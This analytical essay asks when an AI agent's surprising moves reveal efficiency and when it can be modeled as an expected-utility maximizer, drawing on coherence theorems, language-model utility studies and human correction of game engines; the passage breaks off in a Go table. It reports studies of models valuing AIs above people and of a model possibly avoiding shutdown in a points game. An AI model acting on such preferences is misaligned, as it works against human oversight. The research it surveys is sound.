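When an agent plays X instead of the Y we expected, whether to suspect a flaw in Y or a hidden merit in X depends on which plan we understood less well. If Y is flawed, the surprising move can mean that the agent's chances are worse than we thought. Suppose an observer knows that X wins 50% of the time. Y wins 75% of the time unless the opponent has a hidden reply, which would reduce this to 25%. If the chance of such a reply is 10%, Y wins 70% of the time on average. An agent that never errs will play X only if the reply exists, so when it plays X its chance of winning is 50%, much lower than the observer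 had expected. Arbital argues that if an unlikely move beats all the alternatives, it must be unexpectedly good. That is persuasive when the alternatives are unrelated, since they are unlikely to all be flawed, but a single threat by the opponent can spoil every natural move at once.

An observer can also learn about the world from a surprising action. In *Vingean Agency*, Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. If she wants cheese and turns left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. The inference fails if Bob secretly moved the cheese to the right, because Alice then doesn't know something he knows. The forecaster who did not know about Elga's cloud-seeding was in the same position.

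Yudkowsky's readings all take the agent's goal as given, but a fourth possibility is that we have misidentified it. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) reports that during AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, professional players thought that AlphaGo was making mistakes and that some of the games were even. They were looking at visible territory, whereas AlphaGo was trying to maximize its probability of winning, by however small a margin. A move that gives up ten points of territory to make a narrow win more certain is a mistake if the goal is territory, but correct if the goal is to win.

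An observer should conclude that an agent has a different goal than assumed when many apparent mistakes point the same way and the new goal predicts what happens next. If AlphaGo's only goal is to win, it should keep trading points for safety when it is ahead. A goal invented to explain away one odd move is no help in predicting others. Even a consistent pattern may be a bias rather than a sign of a different goal. An early chess program that moved its queen too often was still designed to win, and it lost games because of the habit. An agent's choices may also not fit any consistent set of preferences.

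A surprising move may also be a plain mistake. After AlphaGo's second win, Yudkowsky wrote that people who claimed to see its mistakes were almost certainly wrong. When AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note that the loss had at least partly invalidated his argument. He now thought the program was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand but a few were actually stupid. An observer of such an agent still has to estimate how often it makes mistakes.

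### The time-machine metaphor

People readily attribute a strange move to a human motive. When Deep Blue declined a short-term advantage, Kasparov wrote that it was "showing a very human sense of danger", as Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) recounts. To avoid such explanations, Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* replaces a mind that desires paperclips with a time machine connected to an output channel. The machine checks how many paperclips the future would contain for each possible output, then produces the output that leads to the most. Someone who pictures a mind might hope to persuade it that people are productive and that it would gain by trading with them. Nobody would try to persuade the time machine, because its choice depends only on whether a future with trade contains more paperclips than one in which it turns people into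 paperclips.

For chess, the time machine metaphor implies that you should predict a modern engine's next move by asking which move will lead to a win. You might have explained a 1985 program's move by its tendency to move its queen. With a 2015 engine, you couldn't find any such tendency without a computer's help, so you could only explain the move as likely to win. You could still guess the wrong move, because you don't know which move wins, and you would be just as unsure what the time machine would play.

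The time machine metaphor is misleading as a guide to what an agent can do. The time machine could immediately produce a 4,096-bit encryption key, because it would see which output opened the lock. A real agent would have to compute the key, which may be infeasible, or get past the lock another way. A time machine built to make money would buy the winning lottery ticket, whereas an efficient agent would probably buy none, because tickets lose money on average. We can foresee both differences, but they don't make the agent inefficient, since we can't find the key or the winning ticket either.

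The metaphor also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, so an observer should use it only after seeing evidence that the agent is efficient in the domain. A time machine playing for a win would never have allowed Kasparov a draw that it could prevent. If he had pictured Deep Blue as a time machine, he would have had even less reason to look for the draw.

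## When does efficiency justify treating an AI as an expected-utility maximizer?

Modeling an agent as an expected-utility maximizer assumes less than modeling it as a time machine, because a maximizer can be wrong about the world. But someone who knew its probabilities and utilities could work out its choices. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky argues that highly capable agents will look like expected-utility maximizers to us. His argument concerns coherence violations, which are patterns of beliefs or choices that no single set of probabilities and utilities can produce.

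### How incoherence wastes money

Suppose a traveler would pay $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 for one from San Francisco to San Jose, and $50 for one from San Jose to Berkeley. After three rides the traveler is back in Berkeley and $150 poorer. No utility function fits these preferences, because each city would need a higher utility than the one before it, all the way around the circle. An observer can see the mistake without knowing which city suits the traveler best, because the traveler could have stayed in Berkeley and kept the $150. The round trip is a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

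The Allais paradox, a well-known pattern in people's choices between gambles, is harder to spot. Arbital's simplified version offers two pairs of options.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second pair | 10% chance of $1 million | 9% chance of $5 million |

Most people choose A from the first pair and B from the second. If $0 has a utility of 0, and $1 million and $5 million have utilities a and b, then choosing A from the first pair requires a > 0.9b. Choosing B from the second requires 0.09b > 0.1a, or 0.9b > a, so no utilities are consistent with both choices.

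A bookmaker can turn this into a loss with two ten-sided dice, which give a number from 00 to 99, and a switch. With the switch at A, the player wins $1 million on 90 to 99. At B, the player wins $5 million on 91 to 99. These are the options of the second pair, so a typical player pays a cent to move the switch from A to B. The bookmaker then rolls the die for the tens digit. If it shows a 9, the player faces the first pair, with $1 million for certain at A, and pays another cent to move the switch back. The switch is then where it started, and the player is down two cents. If the die shows anything else, the player wins nothing and is down one cent. In either case, the player would have done better to leave the switch at A.

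### From wasted money to apparent coherence

Efficiency rules out any mistake of this kind that the observer can foresee, because an observer who can predict the taxi rides can also see that staying put would be better by the traveler's own standards.

Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect this much efficiency without assuming it. Coherence violations lead to dominated behavior, and strong, general optimization removes dominated behavior if finding a better alternative takes little computation. A more capable agent can easily find anything that people can foresee with their own limited computing power. So people should not expect to foresee coherence violations in a highly optimized agent.

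Optimization here covers any process that favors what works better. A training program that rewards an AI for its results will give less reward for circular taxi rides. Programmers who have to pay for the rides will try to stop them, and an agent that can modify itself may do so too. All three can act against the rides because they lose $150, without using the concept of expected utility.

Yudkowsky concludes only that people will not be able to predict any large, specific violation of coherence by an advanced agent. He does not claim perfect coherence, which would take more computing power than any real agent has. By the laws of probability, for example, "A and B" is never more likely than A alone. But suppose someone asks an agent about a difficult mathematical claim A, and it answers 30%. They then ask about "A and B", where B is a lemma that helps to prove A. Thinking about B shows the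 agent how the proof might go, so it answers 60%. Anyone comparing the two answers can see the conflict, even though the agent received no new evidence about the world. According to Arbital, it is plausible that advanced agents will strictly obey some bounded standard of coherence that allows for such cases, but the argument does not rely on this because nobody knows what the standard is. Logical induction is a candidate, but its guarantees hold only in the long run.

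### The gaps Yudkowsky concedes

Some violations of expected-utility theory may not harm the agent. Suppose an agent has circular preferences among three shades of blue but would never give up anything to get one shade instead of another. Correcting these preferences would use computing power for no benefit, so even a very capable agent might keep them. People might predict this violation, but they could not use it to make the agent lose anything it values.

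An optimization process may also be strong but narrow. Training that never involves gambles could produce a very capable agent without penalizing the Allais pattern. The agent would later remove the pattern from itself unless it found the pattern tolerable.

There may also be a theory of choice, unknown to us, that is better than expected utility and conflicts with it. Yudkowsky answers that we could use this possibility to predict a specific violation only if we knew the theory and it led the agent into something like the taxi circuit. His answer supports the claim that we cannot foresee violations, but it does not support predictions based on expected utility, which would be the wrong theory for an agent that followed the better one.

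The last gap is between "we cannot predict a violation" and "we should reason about the agent as if it were coherent". According to Arbital, there is no known relevant case where this step fails. It could fail if an agent's preferences changed unpredictably from day to day. A single utility function would then mispredict some of the agent's choices, although no observer could say in advance which ones. The coherent model may still be the best one available, but the observer should have less confidence in its predictions than its exact form suggests.

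### Will powerful agents be highly optimized?

The argument applies only to agents shaped by strong, general optimization. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* gives two reasons to expect this of any AI powerful enough to affect humanity's survival. The practical ways of building such an AI involve a lot of optimization, and an AI that became powerful without it would then optimize itself. Either reason would be sufficient. Yudkowsky gave the claim a 75% probability.

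Yudkowsky's counterexample is a system that people create by running known algorithms with enormous computing power, and then prevent from changing itself or building other agents. Such a system would have to avoid both kinds of optimization at once. He thinks stopping it from optimizing itself would be harder than building it without much optimization.

A commenter doubts that selecting for power would leave mainly agents shaped by general optimization, and considers several meanings of "general". Another critic points out that some known algorithms are highly optimized, such as Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest route. Its routes never contain a pointless loop, but we can't infer from this how it would choose between gambles, because it doesn't choose between gambles at all. Strong optimization supports expecting coherence only in the tasks it covers, and it is not clear that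 the optimization of current language models covers everything. Developers reward them for succeeding at tasks such as programming, but this need not make them consistent about the value of a hotel room.

### Does the conclusion predict anything?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepts that we could view a superintelligent agent as maximizing expected utility, but objects that we can view any agent this way. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and take any rule for choosing actions. Define

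U(h, a) = 1 if the rule picks action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Any such rule earns the highest possible utility at every step. A robot that twitches at random maximizes a function of this kind, and so does our traveler, who may prefer riding in circles. If every behavior maximizes some utility function, we can't predict anything from the claim that an agent maximizes one unless we limit which functions are allowed.

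Shah argues that mathematics alone cannot show that an intelligent agent will pursue goals, so any argument that it will also needs facts about how people build agents. He does not claim that anyone will build a twitching superintelligence. He notes that in a world without chance, most of the requirements of expected-utility theory become irrelevant. The remaining requirement is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, and he doubts that anyone could derive a danger to humanity from that.

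A defender of Yudkowsky's argument replies that this ignores how agents come to exist. If training scores an agent on later outcomes, running in circles will get a low score, so training will not produce an agent that overwhelmingly prefers running in circles. This seems right, but it assumes that the agent cares about outcomes, which is the premise Shah said was missing. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) assumes this too by considering only values over the state of the world at some final time. A critic of the defender's reply expects powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thinks that this claim needs its own argument and has no airtight proof.

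Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asks what would count as observing incoherence in the real world. If preferences concern only the state of the world at a moment, the taxi circuit looks incoherent, but this definition excludes many reasonable goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, or to play a whole song and not just its last note, and no single moment shows whether they succeeded. Letting preferences concern whole histories allows these goals, but it also allows a preference for riding in circles for its own sake.

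Even under the first definition, the traveler is not strictly incoherent, because they never return to exactly the same state. They are older, and they remember the rides. People normally ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later, we conclude that their preferences are inconsistent, even though they now remember the first offer. No theorem determines which differences to ignore. An observer who doesn't know all of the agent's beliefs can also justify almost any action by attributing some strange set of beliefs to the agent. Ngo would therefore stop using formal coherence to predict real behavior and speak instead of goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgment.

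This objection is serious when we infer an agent's goals only from its behavior, but weaker when we know beforehand what counts as success. In chess, winning on move 40 and winning on move 60 count as the same result. One reply to Shah extends this idea by treating two histories as the same outcome if no optimization process in our world is likely to favor one over the other. No such process is likely to favor one random sequence of robot twitches over another, so no utility function over these outcomes could single out the sequence the robot produced. Saying that an agent maximizes utility then rules out some behavior, but only because of a factual claim about what such processes favor.

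### Can an agent avoid waste without a utility function?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks the link between incoherence and dominated behavior. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he examines the results that people cite for it. By the best-known one, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences between gambles obey four axioms:

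- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

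The taxi circuit violates transitivity. The Allais pattern violates independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair mixed with a 90% chance of nothing. But dominated strategies do not appear in the theorem itself. Dutch-book arguments connect incoherence with certain loss, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects undominated policies with maximizing expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

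Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. It may well not, in which case you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

A gap in your preferences allows you to waste money but doesn't force you to. Suppose you own the egg and a dollar. You trade them for the album, which you like no less, and then trade the album for the egg alone, which you like no less than the album. You have lost a dollar. You can avoid this by never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, you would refuse the egg alone. Thornley argues that this rule makes an agent immune to every such scheme against incomplete preferences. If the agent's strict preferences are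 transitive, and it knows which trades are coming and can reason backward from them, the rule also never requires it to act against its preferences. Yet no utility function represents the agent, because its preferences are incomplete.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argued in 2022 that violating any of the four axioms exposes an agent to losses. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the three axioms other than completeness assume completeness, so they may not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences either.

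A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objects that the theorems do exist, and that refuting the argument would take a stronger case against completeness. Others complain that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. These are fair complaints about the title, but they don't address the egg example. An observer can be sure that Thornley's agent will never throw away a dollar without knowing whether it will take the egg or the album. The observer would also have to know what the agent has already turned down, because an agent that has refused the egg with the dollar will refuse the plain egg, while one that has not may accept it.

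### Pressure toward coherence

The replies so far concern what logically follows. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that we should ask how coherence changes the probabilities of different behaviors. Every behavior fits some utility function, but agents may still be much more likely to behave in some ways than in others.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, also distinguishes between looking coherent and being coherent. She imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing that the owner will use the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the first membership offered. An outsider could say that the program likes this exact sequence of purchases. But the program may instead want its owner to have a gym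 membership, preferably a good one, and to keep their money, while weighing these aims differently in each comparison. In that case it is wasting something it wants, which gives it a reason to change. Its developers and owner have the same reason to change it, and competing programs that waste less have an advantage.

Grace expects this kind of change to make an agent more consistent without giving it strange new goals. An agent that values one red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will more likely settle on twelve than come to want some particular sequence of trades. It will waste less and pursue its aims more effectively. On this view, coherence and goal-directed behavior usually increase together, although neither logically requires the other.

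Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. She points out that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists conditions under which the pressure would change an agent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, stand to lose enough to make the problem worth its attention, respond to the loss by becoming more coherent, and be able to alter its own preferences. These conditions closely resemble the premises of the self-correction argument and can fail in the same ways.

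Shah largely agrees with Grace about agents that already have goals, however weak or confused. But he doubts that intelligence alone gives an agent goals, and questions whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything. Ngo replies to Grace that the main gap is instead that nobody can yet explain what an agent's internal preferences are except by describing what it tends to do. The gym example depends on this missing explanation, since Grace tells us what the program wants, while somebody would have to find that out for a real program.

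### Measuring the utilities of language models

One way to find out is to ask. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the options in the opposite order and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), so the probability of choosing x over y is

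Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The larger the gap between the averages, the more reliably the model should choose x. If one set of averages and variances fits all the answers well, the preferences are coherent in this sense.

Larger models had more definite preferences, and these fitted a utility function better. Mazeika and colleagues also took outcomes three at a time and looked for circular preferences like the traveler's. A model that tossed a coin for each comparison would produce a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. For the largest models, the probability of a circle was below 1%. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, and that developers did not intend some of the values, such as valuing AIs above people in some cases.

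The rarity of circular preferences is good evidence of a stable ranking, but it is far from enough to show that an agent maximizes expected utility. People who make the Allais choices also have a stable ranking, since they prefer $5 million to $1 million and $1 million to nothing. They are inconsistent only when they have to compare how much better one prize is than another.

Research from 2026 suggests that language models have similar trouble. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* had models choose from menus of assets that differed in expected return and risk. It reports that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not, and that the instability appears only when the model is close to indifferent. This is a reason to use a ranking to predict easy choices but not close ones.

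Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models directly for numbers, such as how much a person with certain tastes would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They measured how far the answers departed from the closest self-consistent utility function and found large, persistent inconsistencies. This shows that a model can fail to produce one consistent set of values even when its task is to describe one. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so the results do not show that their own preferences conflict.

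The largest gap is between what models choose in a questionnaire and what they do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studies models' choices instead of their stated preferences partly for this reason, and cites an earlier comparison that found only moderate coherence between the two. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model works harder for an outcome that it ranks highly. They first repeated the questionnaire with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, using religions, animal species, countries and policies as subjects. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

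The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations, supposedly for a competition. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. In each of 8,400 pairs, the same model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of other language models, which did not see the promises, picked the better entry. In separate comparisons, Zhou and Ackerman changed other parts of the prompt.

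| Entry whose wins they counted | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea for a strong effort | no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since pleading with them to try harder improved it, but the prospect of an outcome they ranked highly did not improve it.

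An expected-utility maximizer could behave this way if it did not believe the sponsor was real, because a promise it thought was fictional would not affect its expected utility. The experiment therefore tests the models' beliefs along with their preferences. The result for harmful outcomes shows that models do not ignore everything a sponsor promises. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, which could lower the quality of their work whether or not they believe the promise. The experiment does show that a utility function can predict a model's questionnaire answers very well without predicting its effort at all. Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence grows with scale, so larger models might behave differently, but someone would have to test this.

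### When the model is justified

These results and objections suggest three conditions for treating an AI as an expected-utility maximizer.

First, the observer has to know the agent's goal independently of the behavior they want to predict. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a game. A language model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and the prompt tells it that its goal is to maximize points. But if it picks 3, its operators will supposedly shut it down for a period whose length is rated from 0 to 10. An observer who assumes that the model cares only about points will call any choice of 2 a mistake, while another may conclude that the model values staying switched on. If the model picks 3 when the period is long and 2 when it is short, a third observer can still claim that it likes long shutdowns.

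The agent must also have faced strong selection in the relevant domain. Suppose a delivery company trains a program for years to reduce the cost of its routes, and measures that cost every day. We can be confident that the program will not send a truck around a pointless circuit, because training would have penalized it. But if the program has never had to choose which of two injured drivers to help first, this training gives us no reason to expect it to make such choices consistently. A program that pursues a goal well inside its domain also may not pursue that goal everywhere. For example, chess programs do not usually shut down other programs to free up memory, although this could help them win.

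Finally, the question must be about outcomes. The expected-utility model is useful for predicting whether the delivery program will miss an obvious saving, but poor for predicting which of several equally cheap routes it will take. It also works poorly if the agent cares about its actions in themselves, and not only their results. An agent that refuses to lie whatever the consequences may look inconsistent to an observer who considers only results. The observer could write the agent's rule as a utility function over histories, but would first have to find out what the rule is.

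Under these conditions, efficiency justifies a claim about behavior that people can foresee, but it does not show that the agent contains a utility function or calculates expected values. The delivery program might use a list of rules that, after years of correction, produce consistent, low-cost choices. We can represent the program as minimizing cost, but we cannot infer from this whether it will keep doing so after its training changes.

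*Contra “Strong Coherence”* proposes that people, other animals and AI systems trained by similar methods have "values" that influence their decisions only in some situations, rather than one permanent goal. A commenter accepts much of this but expects such agents to remove conflicts among the values they care most about. These agents could then stop wasting money without becoming utility maximizers in everything, which might require giving up values they already have. Another commenter points out that such agents might still build something that maximizes a fixed goal, for example by wrapping a mind in a program that scores its plans.

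Ngo compares utility to the health points in a computer game, where a character dies when its points run out. In the discussion of Grace's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo replies that a theorem showing doctors how to use health points to decide whom to treat first would be a great advance, even if nobody could define "damage". Ngo agrees that it could help with that decision, but thinks a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would struggle, because health points do not describe cells, tissues or metabolic pathways.

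## Can people still improve on chess engines?

Chess engines, the programs that analyze and play chess, meet the conditions for the expected-utility model better than most AI systems. The rules fix the goal, developers have selected engines for winning for decades, and only the result counts. Chess also allows a practical test of instrumental efficiency, which is to see whether a person who can overrule the engine improves its play. The last major match between a person and an engine was in 2006, when the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost to a program on a desktop computer, so engines have been superhuman for about twenty years. But a weaker player can still help a stronger one if they make different mistakes.

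### From freestyle to correspondence chess

Kasparov introduced a form of this test, advanced chess, the year after he lost to Deep Blue. Each player consults an engine but decides the moves. Freestyle chess, which began with a tournament in 2004, also allows teams and any other kind of help. Two American amateurs won a freestyle tournament in 2005 against grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov later attributed their win to the way they ran three computers and directed them to look deeply into the right positions. At that time, teams of people and engines also beat engines playing alone.

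Directing the search mattered because an engine's evaluation can change as it calculates further. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Kramnik's 2004 title match with Peter Leko. Kramnik relied on an engine that at first rated a position as winning for him. Leko let his own engine calculate more deeply and found that Leko's mating attack would win. Engines now solve that position easily, but the grandmaster Anish Giri explains that top players still use powerful engines in the cloud instead of free ones for similar reasons.

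People and engines now play together mainly in correspondence chess. Opponents exchange moves through a server, often taking days over each one, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. Most games between the best players end in draws. KSZGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* describes a recent final in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares so that memorized openings are of little use. Seven finalists played each other twice from August 2022 to June 2026. The standard tie-breaks were not enough, so the organizers had to add one that favored the player with the lower rating.

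We would expect many draws if people contributed nothing, but also if both sides played almost perfectly, because chess is probably a draw with best play. A person might find a better move than the engine's and increase a slight advantage, but the result won't show this if the opponent's engine can still hold the draw. Wins are also hard to interpret, because the winner may have had a faster computer. Measuring the person's contribution would require a statistical comparison with the same engine playing alone on the same hardware.

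Players who compete without engines still prepare with them, and have come to trust them. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) reports that players sometimes doubted engines' evaluations, especially in closed positions, where pawns block each other and little can move. In September 2020, the free engine Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network, which, according to the paper, removed almost all doubt. Players could treat the recommended move as the best one and focus on understanding it. The paper describes what players believe and doesn't test whether they are right, but professionals have strong reasons to notice if engines often miss better moves.

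The former world champion Magnus Carlsen says he looks for ideas that engines miss, either entirely or in a short search, and uses them to surprise opponents in positions he knows better than they do. Such a move can work without being the best one, because the opponent is a person who prepared with an engine and may not find the best replies that the engine's analysis assumes. So even if people can't improve on an engine's moves against perfect play, they may still be able to find better moves for beating a particular person.

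### Fortresses and Penrose's position

People can most clearly correct engines in fortresses, positions where the weaker side can draw because the stronger side cannot break through. The mathematician Roger Penrose proposed an extreme example. White has only a king and four pawns, while Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. But the pawns lock Black's queen and rooks into a corner, and all three bishops move on dark squares. As long as White keeps the king on light squares, the bishops cannot attack it and the game is a draw.

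A person can make this argument in a few steps, and it covers every future move. An engine that searches move by move finds a huge advantage for Black at the end of almost every line it examines. Searching further changes little until the engine reaches a draw under the rules, after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

People can often predict the direction of the error too, so the engine is not epistemically efficient here. Zahavy and colleagues describe how a web version of Stockfish, not running at full strength, evaluated variations on Penrose's position. It recognized the draw when Black had one bishop but not when Black had two. When the researchers gave White many extra bishops confined to light squares, it wrongly favored White. Someone who recognizes a fortress can therefore often predict that an engine will overrate the side with more pieces.

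Fortresses also arise in games between engines. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Lc0, an open-source engine modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, built a fortress from a lost position and drew against Stockfish. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish rated the position at +7, roughly a seven-pawn advantage. For over 100 moves its rating stayed above +3, which normally means a better than 99% chance of winning. The researchers' neural network gave a 76% chance of a draw and strongly preferred the only move that secured it. An observer with a second engine can therefore correct Stockfish's rating without understanding fortresses.

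### A team of different players

Zahavy and colleagues tested whether a varied team of programs could fill such gaps. They extended AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, to a team of ten players inside one neural network, with the player's number as an extra input. One player was rewarded only for game results. The other nine were also rewarded for reaching arrangements of pieces unlike those of their most similar teammate. Each player searched every puzzle separately, and a rule then chose one player's answer from the search results without knowing the solution.

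Two of the puzzle sets contained positions meant to confuse engines. The Challenge set tested whether a program could find the right moves in 15 puzzles. In the Penrose set, a program had to estimate the result of 53 positions, including fortresses and variations on two Penrose positions. The conventional engines had 20 minutes per move, and the AlphaZero players had an equivalent amount of search.

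| Program | Challenge set solved | Penrose set solved |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 47% | 32% |
| Stockfish 15 | 51% | 57% |
| Crystal, a Stockfish variant that detects fortresses | 53% | 58% |
| AlphaZero | 30% | 45% |
| AlphaZero team, one answer chosen by the rule | 42% | 50% |
| AlphaZero team, at least one player correct | 53% | 55% |

The researchers chose difficult positions, so these scores don't show how often engines err in ordinary games. Some could never arise in a real game because they contain too many bishops. But even with 20 minutes, Stockfish 15 misjudged more than two-fifths of the Penrose set. Zahavy and colleagues write that people can solve most such puzzles, although their experiments compare only programs. The exact figures may be unreliable, because elsewhere the paper reports two different AlphaZero scores on the Penrose set, 3.64% and 40.88%, for the same smaller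 search size.

The team sometimes failed to choose the right answer even when one of its players had found it. For 53% of the puzzles in the Challenge set, at least one player found the solution, but the rule for choosing among the players' answers got only 42% right, no more than the player trained purely to win. A team with a human adviser can also fail to choose the adviser's answer when it is right.

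The rule worked better in complete games. The researchers played the team against AlphaZero from 74 openings, and for each opening they chose a player who had done well in other games from it. The team won 57% of the points this way, compared with 54% for its best single player. The varied team also solved more puzzles than repeated searches by that best player, which supports the earlier suspicion that copies of an agent share most of its blind spots. So a program far above human level could still gain from players with different habits.

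AlphaZero could also learn most of the puzzles when its training included them. Zahavy and colleagues started half of its practice games from puzzle positions, without providing solutions. Its score rose from 4% to 96% on the Penrose set and from 12% to 76% on the Challenge set. In terms of the self-correction argument, the program could represent the pattern and act on it, but its normal practice had not led it to learn the pattern. What it learned transferred poorly. When the researchers left Penrose's original position and its variations out of training, it solved only 12% of them.

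People can sometimes help with the search itself. Zahavy and colleagues report that the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, who tested Lc0 on fortresses in 2021, got better results by considering several of its suggested moves and guiding it through the stages of a position. This is direct evidence that human advice can improve an engine's results, but only in positions he selected because they are hard for engines.

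Stockfish has since reached version 18. *PAWN* (2026) gives it an Elo rating of 3692, compared with 2747 for the first version. That gap of 945 points predicts that the first version would average less than half a point per hundred games against version 18. But ratings measure results over whole games, so they are weak evidence of how an engine handles positions that seldom occur. Stockfish 18's rating doesn't show whether it now recognizes most of the Penrose set or still misjudges much of it.

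### Perfect play in Nim and poker

A program can also struggle with a game in which one simple rule gives perfect play in every position. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Each heap can be written as a sum of different powers of two. A player can force a win by leaving a position in which every power appears an even number of times across the heaps. For example, heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 2 + 1, 4, and 4 + 1. Only the 2 appears an odd number of times, so the winning move is to take two objects from the heap of 3. Any reply makes at least one power appear an odd number of times, and the player can make all the counts even again each time until no objects are left.

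Bei Zhou and Søren Riis found that AlphaZero-style self-play training could learn small games of Nim but progressed much more slowly as the games grew. The rule for telling who is winning depends on every heap at once. If one heap is hidden, the others usually give no clue about who is winning, whereas half a chessboard often gives some. A person who knows the rule could easily correct such a program, even if they could not correct a chess engine.

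In poker, researchers can evaluate a strategy against every possible opponent by measuring its exploitability, the average amount that the best possible reply would win from it. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that chooses each option with equal probability has an exploitability of zero. If it plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so with a stake of $1 the agent's exploitability is 25 cents a round. In a small enough game, a computer can calculate the best reply exactly. In a larger one, any winning reply that researchers find gives a minimum for the exploitability, but if they find none, one may still exist.

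*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of poker mistake. An expected-value mistake is an action that loses money against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is a sound action taken too often or too rarely, like playing rock half the time in rock-paper-scissors. Playing rock that often loses nothing on average against an opponent who chooses each option equally often, so the mistake can't be detected from the results of a match against that opponent.

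Provost and colleagues had language models play two-player Texas hold'em against their company's program, GTO Wizard AI. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 big blinds per hundred hands after adjusting for luck (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). For comparison, strong professionals win about 5 per hundred from their opponents. The program does not adapt to its opponents, so the models' losses reflect only expected-value mistakes. But GPT-5.3 also re-raised an opening bet only with its best hands, which would let an attentive opponent guess its cards. The researchers describe their program's exploitability as close to zero, but the win rates they report do not measure this.

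Frequency mistakes matter in poker because players have hidden information. In ordinary chess, an opponent gains nothing by predicting your best move. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) study Fog of War chess, which hides part of the board from each player. They explain that a strong player must choose some moves at random, or an opponent who knows the player's strategy can exploit it. An observer therefore can't always identify a mistake from a single move, because the mistake may be how often the agent makes that move.

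### Which lost points are errors?

Even when all the information is visible, counting errors requires knowing the agent's goal. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) compared 200 recent games between professionals with 200 computer tournament games between programs ranging from amateur level to superhuman. They counted a move as an error if KataGo, a strong Go program, estimated that it lost more than three points compared with KataGo's preferred move.

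| Players | Error rate, all positions | Error rate, contested positions |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 0.210 | 0.021 |
| Professionals | 0.050 | 0.044 |

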